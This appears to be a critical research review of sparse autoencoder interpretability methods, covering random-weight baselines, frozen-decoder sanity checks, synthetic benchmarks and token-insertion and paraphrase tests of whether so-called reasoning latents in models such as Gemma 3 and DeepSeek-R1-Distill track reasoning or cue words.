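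In Pythia-6.9B before any training, a layer-12 latent fires on "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes. In a version with random weights but trained embeddings, another layer-12 latent fires on "small". Llama's explanation for this latent was adjectives describing size, or nouns for things described by their size. A network with random layers can't have learned the concept of size in layer 12, so the explanation makes a token detector sound much more abstract than it is.

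Random networks produce token latents because they treat each token consistently. Let $o$ be a vector with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other vocabulary entry. The embedding is $Eo$, where $E$ is the embedding table. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W(Eo) = (WE)\,o$$

Each token's direction changes, but exactly one token is still active at each position, which is ideal for an SAE. Heap and colleagues make this argument for sparse inputs in general. Real layers also have attention and nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, they found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure and some that random networks increase it, but they did not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

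The control breaks this consistency by giving "bank" a different random vector each time it appears. Its low scores show that the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. But the control also destroys nearly all the information in the text, so outscoring the control is a very weak test.

Token entropy did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Latents in deeper layers of the trained models were less concentrated on single tokens, as one would expect if attention gradually adds context, while those in the randomised models stayed concentrated. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the control had the highest entropy and its latents made no sense.

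Looking at entropy and explanation score together for each latent is more informative. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanation scores. The trained model showed a weaker version of this trend, but it also had latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents fire on many different tokens in a way that a written explanation can predict. They are the best candidates for concept latents, although a latent that simply fires on a list of first names could also have high entropy and a high score.

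Heap and colleagues calculated entropy only from the passages where each latent fired most strongly, which may make latents look narrower than they are. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens that strongly activated their Arabic-script latent were Arabic, but only 25% of those that barely activated it were. They therefore sampled from the whole range of activations when they scored explanations. Repeating the entropy comparison across the whole range would show whether the difference between trained and random models holds for weaker activations.

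Heap and colleagues claim that average explanation scores can't show whether an SAE has learned anything beyond token identity from a trained model, and their results support this well for the Pythia family. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing beyond token identity.

### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also randomise part of the SAE instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder is frozen, so its directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, the decoder is "soft-frozen", so its directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder is frozen, so training can adjust when each latent crosses its threshold but not its encoder direction.

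These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 72% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 80% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 73% | 0.64 |

The probes classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Explanation scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

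Korznikov and colleagues overstate the similarity when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across their models and designs, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 with a single-latent probe and in 20 on editing. In the table, it also scores five points higher than the best restricted version with five-latent probes. But the gaps are small enough to support their weaker conclusion, that good results on these tests don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful latents.

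The explanation scores are harder to interpret because they depend only on where a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so it can learn to detect tokens or concepts as usual. Its decoder isn't very restricted either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The score of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that random latents are interpretable.

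The frozen encoder is a better test of the explanation score, and the difference there was much larger, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That's still surprisingly many for latents with random encoder directions, and token identity may be part of the reason. If all the activations for a token lie close together, a high threshold on a random direction will pick out the few tokens that lie furthest along it. Korznikov and colleagues show that some latents in the restricted SAEs seem to represent broader ideas, such as words for kindness. Measuring the token entropy of these latents would help show whether they respond to more than a short list of words.

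### Synthetic activations with known answers

Nobody knows the correct set of latents for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

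When all directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When the most common directions were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

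The drop from 99.9% to 43% shows how much a test can miss when it leaves out the unequal frequencies found in language. The top-k SAE's advantage in the artificial test also didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its restricted versions came about as close to the fully trained version as those of other designs did to theirs. Success on synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to which SAE will work best on language.

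Even with unequal frequencies, these activations lack the main source of lexical confounds. Each direction is active independently of the others, whereas in language, the concept of finance is much more likely to be present when the current token is "mortgage". Independent directions therefore can't test whether an SAE separates a concept from its usual words. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with correlated directions, and the top-k SAE again recovered directions best. But correlation alone doesn't reproduce the structure of text, where every position has exactly one current token and a concept can last for many positions.

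### Why small test models can be misleading

Two kinds of small model gave more reassuring results than the Pythia models. According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers in Bricken and colleagues' work. Bricken and colleagues report that, apart from the single-token latents, they could interpret little of what the SAE learned from their model with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues also cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs trained on chess models recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

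Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts relate to the input differently in chess than in language. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so an SAE that only separates tokens will find latents that people can interpret. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't necessarily appear as a rare unit in the input, so a random network can preserve the input without giving the SAE anything that looks like the concept. A test on chess can therefore make learned concepts seem easier to tell from surface cues than they are in language, where the two overlap.

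Model size also seems to matter. In the Pythia models, explanation scores for random versions were relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap to the trained version narrowed in larger models. Dictionary size may be one reason, because Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 latents per activation dimension. The smallest model's SAEs therefore had 32,768 latents, fewer than its roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries, while the largest model's had 262,144, enough for several per token. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, since even the smaller dictionary could cover all the common tokens.

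In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) offer a compromise between artificial activations and full-sized language models. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Because they know which neurons produced each MLP output, they can check whether an SAE recovers those neurons. The neurons had an average explanation score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

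This model processes real sentences with unequal word frequencies, so it avoids some of the problems with synthetic data. But its explanation scores can't show how many of its neurons represent concepts. In one example, first-layer neurons fire on the tokens "for", "something" and "to". A neuron in the last layer responds to "loud noise" and "loud bang", and could be detecting loud sounds or just the word "loud". Simple stories may make it harder to tell which, because they probably express each concept with fewer words and use fewer words in more than one sense. Measuring the neuron's response to "deafening crash" and "loud shirt" would be a better test than another explanation score.

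## Testing "reasoning" latents by inserting tokens and paraphrasing

Editing a text and checking whether a latent still fires tests the latent more directly than scoring a written explanation of it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for latents that appear to detect reasoning. Several groups had reported such latents in models that write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. But chains of thought also have characteristic words, such as "Wait", "But" and "Let", so a latent for one of those words can easily be mistaken for a reasoning latent.

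### Choosing candidates by contrast

The usual way to find reasoning latents is to run the model on reasoning text and on other text, then keep the latents whose activations differ most. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts of each kind and cut them to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts were chains of thought for hard mathematics problems (the s1K dataset) or for general questions (General Inquiry), and the other texts came from The Pile. They recorded each latent's highest value in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

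$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here the two $\bar a$ are the latent's averages on the two kinds of text, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The 100 latents with the largest $d$ became the candidates for that model, layer and dataset. In the main experiments, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separate the two kinds of text.

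A latent that detects only a single word can score higher than that. Suppose a latent is 1 in every text that contains "Wait" and 0 in all others. If "Wait" occurs in half of the reasoning texts and 2% of the non-reasoning texts, the latent's $d$ is 1.31.

Chains of thought also differ from The Pile in subject, format and use of "I", so the contrast will pick up latents for mathematical notation and first-person writing too. Comparing chains of thought with direct answers to the same questions would remove some of these differences. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens probably adds another bias, because chains of thought tend to open with stock phrases such as "First, I need to".

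The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates found with s1K were also found with General Inquiry. Latents that track general reasoning should have appeared on both lists more often.

Ma and colleagues also required an AUROC of at least 0.6, so they were unlikely to select more specialised latents. If a latent never fires on ordinary text and fires on a fraction $p$ of reasoning texts, its AUROC is $0.5 + p/2$, counting ties as half, so it must fire on at least 20% of the reasoning texts to qualify. A latent for proof by contradiction would probably fall below that cutoff, however well it tracked such proofs.

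### Why a sparsity penalty might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect latents for cue words. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread equally across $k-1$ other directions. The SAE's dictionary contains all $k$ directions exactly, so the SAE would reconstruct $h$ perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

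With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' absolute values, the best solution moves every coordinate $\lambda/2$ closer to zero and removes those that were smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue's latent gets the value $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. The other coordinates each have a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so most of them disappear when $k$ is large. The theorem limits how much of the variation remains, measured as expected squared length:

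$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert^2 \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the cutoff is 0.25. The cue's latent is 0.75 for every $k$. If the variation covers four directions, each coordinate has a typical size of 0.5, and the SAE keeps about 42% of the variation's squared length. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, only about one coordinate in 80 exceeds the cutoff, and the SAE keeps about 0.2%. The theorem's upper limit here is 1.4%.

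Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest latents. The variation disappears even though no other latent represents it, unlike in absorption, where a word-specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role.

The proof depends on how large each component is, not on whether it represents words or reasoning. Because $g$ averages to zero, different pieces of reasoning in the model share no direction apart from the cue. If they shared another direction as strong as the cue, the SAE would keep it equally well. The SAE would also keep the variation if each text used one of 100 reasoning patterns at full strength instead of a little of all 100. The theorem therefore gives a reason to suspect that latents track cues, but only experiments can show whether real activations resemble this model. Ma and colleagues also describe the theory's value as motivational.

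### Inserting a latent's top tokens

Token injection tests whether a few words are enough to activate a latent outside reasoning text. For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues ranked single tokens and two- and three-token phrases by the latent's average activation across their occurrences in the reasoning texts. Then they inserted some of the top tokens or phrases into texts from The Pile.

Tokens or phrases were inserted into the text in eight ways. Four used three of the latent's top ten tokens, placing them at the start, scattering them through the text, substituting them for random words or adding them as a comma-separated list. The other four inserted phrases, in some cases to keep a token with the words that usually come before it. Three tokens make up about 5% of a 64-token text.

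Ma and colleagues compared 500 edited texts with 500 unedited ones and calculated $d$ again, this time for the effect of the insertion. They classified each latent by whichever of the eight methods had the largest effect:

| Largest effect | Class |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven |
| below 0.2 | context-dependent |

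They also required statistical significance, but with 500 texts in each group an effect of 0.2 already has a p-value of about 0.002, so the requirement makes almost no difference.

The main experiments used middle to late layers, where latents depend less on their top 30 tokens. The table shows the percentage of candidates in the token-driven class ("strong") and in any of the three token-driven classes ("any"):

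| Model | Layer | s1K, strong | s1K, any | General Inquiry, strong | General Inquiry, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 54 | 79 | 47 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 23 | 45 | 33 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 38 | 75 | 29 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 58 | 90 | 46 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 63 | 90 | 47 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 66 | 89 | 39 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46 | 77 | 25 | 59 |

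Averaged over these 14 configurations, 44% of candidates were strongly token-driven and 74% were at least weakly so. Ma and colleagues report that the latter share ranges from 45% to 90% across all 22 of their configurations, but that range holds only for these 14. The other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, widen it to 43% to 96%.

The two Gemma 2 models look quite different from the models in the table. Between 43% and 56% of their candidates responded to insertion, but only 1% to 8% responded strongly. An effect of 0.2 is a small shift in the average, so it is weak evidence that a latent mainly detects words.

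Cohen's $d$ can also make an effect look large when the latent is still far below its usual level on reasoning text, because it compares the increase with the latent's normal variation on ordinary text, which may be tiny. Ma and colleagues report activation levels for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 on s1K. Mean activation across latents was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. But a few latents with huge values dominate these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure insertion closed only about 36% of the gap. This configuration had the fewest token-driven latents in the table, so insertion may come closer to the reasoning level in other configurations.

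### Missing controls

Random variation can't explain the results, even though classifying each latent by the strongest of eight effects makes false positives more likely. If insertion had no effect, fewer than one latent in 100 would reach 0.2 with any of the eight methods.

A more serious possibility is that inserting almost any tokens changes the activations. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, putting tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for about 70% of latents. Language models often have unusual activations at the first few positions, and a text that opens with three unrelated words is also unusual. Inserting three random tokens in the same places would measure this effect, but Ma and colleagues do not report this control.

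They also report no positive control, which would apply the same test to a latent already known to track meaning. A good finance latent might well fire if someone inserted "mortgage", "lender" and "loan" into an article about gardening, because those words are real evidence of finance. The test would then classify the latent as token-driven. Latents that distinguish two senses of a word would be good controls, and running the test on a few dozen of them would help estimate how often it misclassifies a contextual latent.

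Without these controls, the insertion results are good evidence that many candidate latents don't fire only on reasoning, but weaker evidence that they respond only to a few words.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, provide some evidence on how much else the latents use. They repeated the insertion test on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then measured how strongly each position up to the current one influences a latent. If $z$ is the latent's value and $x_t$ is the embedding at position $t$, the influence of that position and its share of the total are

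$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}$$

Position $t$ has a large influence on the latent if a tiny change to the embedding at $t$ would change the latent a lot. Nonlocality is the entropy of each position's share of the total influence, calculated like token entropy but over positions instead of vocabulary entries. With 128 positions, it can't exceed 7 bits. A latent for the name "Robert" in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.98 bits, about the same as if two positions shared the influence equally.

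In the DeepSeek model, token-driven latents averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to about 21 and 26 positions. A random context-dependent latent would score higher than a random token-driven one 73% of the time. The insertion test therefore detects a real but modest difference in how much context latents use. Even the token-driven latents depend on much more than a single word. Many of them may fire on a cue word alone and still respond to the surrounding text.

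A latent can depend on many positions without tracking meaning. For example, one that counts finance words across a whole article would also score high on nonlocality.

### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues examined the context-dependent latents with a second test, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a latent's top tokens and some texts that strongly activate it, and asked for a hypothesis about what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

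- False positives are texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis. They count if the latent exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- False negatives are paraphrases of reasoning texts that activated the latent. They count if the latent stays below 5% of that maximum.

In each round, Gemini wrote five texts of each kind. The search stopped once it had found three valid counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the latent was a genuine reasoning latent. It rejected all 248 latents from the main experiments, 236 of them with high confidence, and all 126 from the other eight configurations.

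These three latents are from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Latent | Gemini's interpretation | Example that activates it | Paraphrase that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | the phrase "First, I need to" | wiping crumbs off a table | adding 7 marbles and 2 marbles |
| 14872 | planning in the first person | working out which car tyre looks low | dividing 4 bananas between 2 friends |
| 491 | "To" plus a goal, then "I need to" | planning how to brew tea | a statement about where AI's ethical risks are greatest |

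The evidence against latent 4010 being a reasoning latent is convincing. It fired just as strongly on text about someone needing to wipe a table as on the original reasoning, and it did not fire on a sum that used different wording.

The other two are more debatable. Someone who works out which tyre is low is arguably reasoning, and several other "non-reasoning" examples involve similar everyday planning. Wang and colleagues, who trained SAEs on whole passages, count planning as one of their five reasoning patterns. The paraphrase that did not activate latent 491 may have lost the deliberation along with the wording, because the writer of the original text considers how to approach a question about ethics, while the paraphrase only states a conclusion. Since Gemini wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement, a second opinion on whether the paraphrases preserved the reasoning would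 have been valuable.

The stopping rule also favours rejection, because a few failures are enough to reject a latent, however often it is right. A latent that responds wrongly to one in ten of Gemini's texts would have about a 79% chance of failing at least three times on each kind of text over ten rounds, with 50 texts of each kind in total. A determined search can probably find some failures in most detectors, including good ones.

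However, the latents seem to have erred much more often than one time in ten. At that rate, fewer than 1% would fail the test within two rounds. Ma and colleagues report in an appendix covering 153 latents that 75% did. This shows that the latents were easy to fool, but it doesn't measure their error rate on ordinary text, because the counterexamples were tailored to each latent.

Lin and colleagues used a paraphrase test that gives each latent a score instead of a verdict. They compared a latent's activation on the original text with its activation on a paraphrase, on the same tokens in random order, and on an unrelated text. The share of activation that a paraphrase retains is

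$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

and $R_{\text{shuffle}}$ is the same calculation for the shuffled text. A latent's score is its median $R_{\text{para}}$ minus its median $R_{\text{shuffle}}$. If the activation is 10 on the original, 2 on an unrelated text, 6 on the paraphrase and 8 on the shuffled text, the score is 0.50 − 0.75, or −0.25. This latent depends more on the words than on what they mean together.

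The median score rose steadily from the token-driven latents to the context-dependent ones. This supports the insertion test, since a different kind of edit produced the same ordering of the classes. But shuffling can miss lexical latents that depend on word order. A latent for the phrase "I need to" would not activate on either the paraphrase or the shuffled text, so its score would be near zero even though it is purely lexical.

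### A strict definition of a reasoning latent

Ma and colleagues call a latent genuine only if it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must also not fire on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and it must remain stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

These conditions are reasonable for a latent presented as *the* detector of reasoning, but too strict for testing whether an SAE represents anything about reasoning. A latent that fires when a calculation requires borrowing from the next column would be informative, but it would fail because it wouldn't fire on most reasoning. A latent that responds partly to "therefore" and partly to the argument before it would also fail.

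Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their results don't rule out latents that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning that is distributed over many latents or encoded nonlinearly. The theorem's assumption that reasoning varies along many directions suggests the second possibility. Testing a probe that combines many latents on the same edited texts would address that possibility more directly than examining more latents one at a time.

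### What steering adds

Researchers often support a claim about a latent by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates from layer 22, adding twice each latent's maximum activation. They then tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

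| Steered latent | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |

Ma and colleagues' abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 24 points on GPQA. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have damaged the model's ability to answer at all. They tried only one steering strength and report no comparison with a random direction of the same size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the latents represent, and Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a reliable test of that.

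Positive results from steering are also hard to interpret. Steering with a latent that makes "Wait" more likely could lead the model to check its work and answer more questions correctly, even if the latent carries no information about the reasoning.

Lin and colleagues examined 25 latents that other researchers had selected for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Those researchers had compared harmful requests on their own with the same requests inside a harmless-looking wrapper. Lin and colleagues found that 21 of the latents fired almost only at the first position of the unwrapped prompt, where there is no earlier text, so they were detecting the start of a prompt. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence against a new type of wrapped attack from 51% to 91%, while steering with the four that did respond to content gave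 50%.

### Studies that reported reasoning latents

The best-known candidate reasoning latents come from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues' *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), which used an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. According to Lin and colleagues, its selection score, ReasonScore, measures how much of a latent's activation falls on a chosen list of reasoning words. Latents that respond to these cue words are therefore likely to be selected. Latents with higher ReasonScores tended to have slightly lower nonlocality (correlation −0.21).

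Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE but chose candidates by contrast, so they didn't necessarily test the latents that Galichin and colleagues had reported. Lin and colleagues did steer with one of those, latent 3466, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Steering | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | – |
| Latent 3466 | 90.4% | 3.9 |
| Random 20% of latents | 90.1% | 3.6 |
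| 20% with the lowest nonlocality | 90.3% | 3.8 |
| 20% with the highest nonlocality | 91.1% | 4.6 |

Steering with a random fifth of the dictionary helped almost as much as steering with latent 3466. The methods aren't fully comparable, because one changes a single latent and the others change thousands at once, at different strengths. Still, a gain of about four points is clearly not specific to a latent that represents reasoning. Lin and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with high-nonlocality and low-nonlocality latents, and both sets did worse than no steering.

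Some evidence supports contrast as a selection method. Lin and colleagues identified 212 latents that fired at least 100 times as often on reasoning text as on ordinary chat. The nonlocality of these latents averaged 5.56 bits, compared with 5.05 for the whole dictionary. They therefore use more context on average, although that context could still consist of typical reasoning vocabulary.

Later work on a related problem is consistent with Ma and colleagues' caution. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined latents that predict whether a model will answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Changing the selected latents shifted the model's preference between right and wrong answers more than changing random active latents did, but it rarely changed the answer. After screening, 26 of the 55 selected units still had a tag for an artefact or a semantic pattern. The findings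 are presented as consistent with the idea that sparsity favours surface cues, but the paper has no separate test of that explanation.

Wang and colleagues' passage-level latent for backtracking comes closest to a counterexample, since it detected most passages even without the usual signal words. Their method also avoids several of the problems above. They looked for specific patterns of reasoning instead of reasoning in general, and they told the model that wrote the passages not to let any cue word predict the pattern perfectly. They also fixed the latent and its cutoff before testing on 100 passages, so they report a detection rate rather than the results of a search for failures.

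The result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' findings, because they tested latents that respond at single positions. Wang and colleagues' own token-level latents also almost never detected these passages. The result suggests that some failures come from how researchers train and select latents, not from sparsity alone. A search like Ma and colleagues', with a fixed number of texts and a reported error rate, would help show whether the backtracking latent relies on other vocabulary, such as words for obstacles and alternatives.
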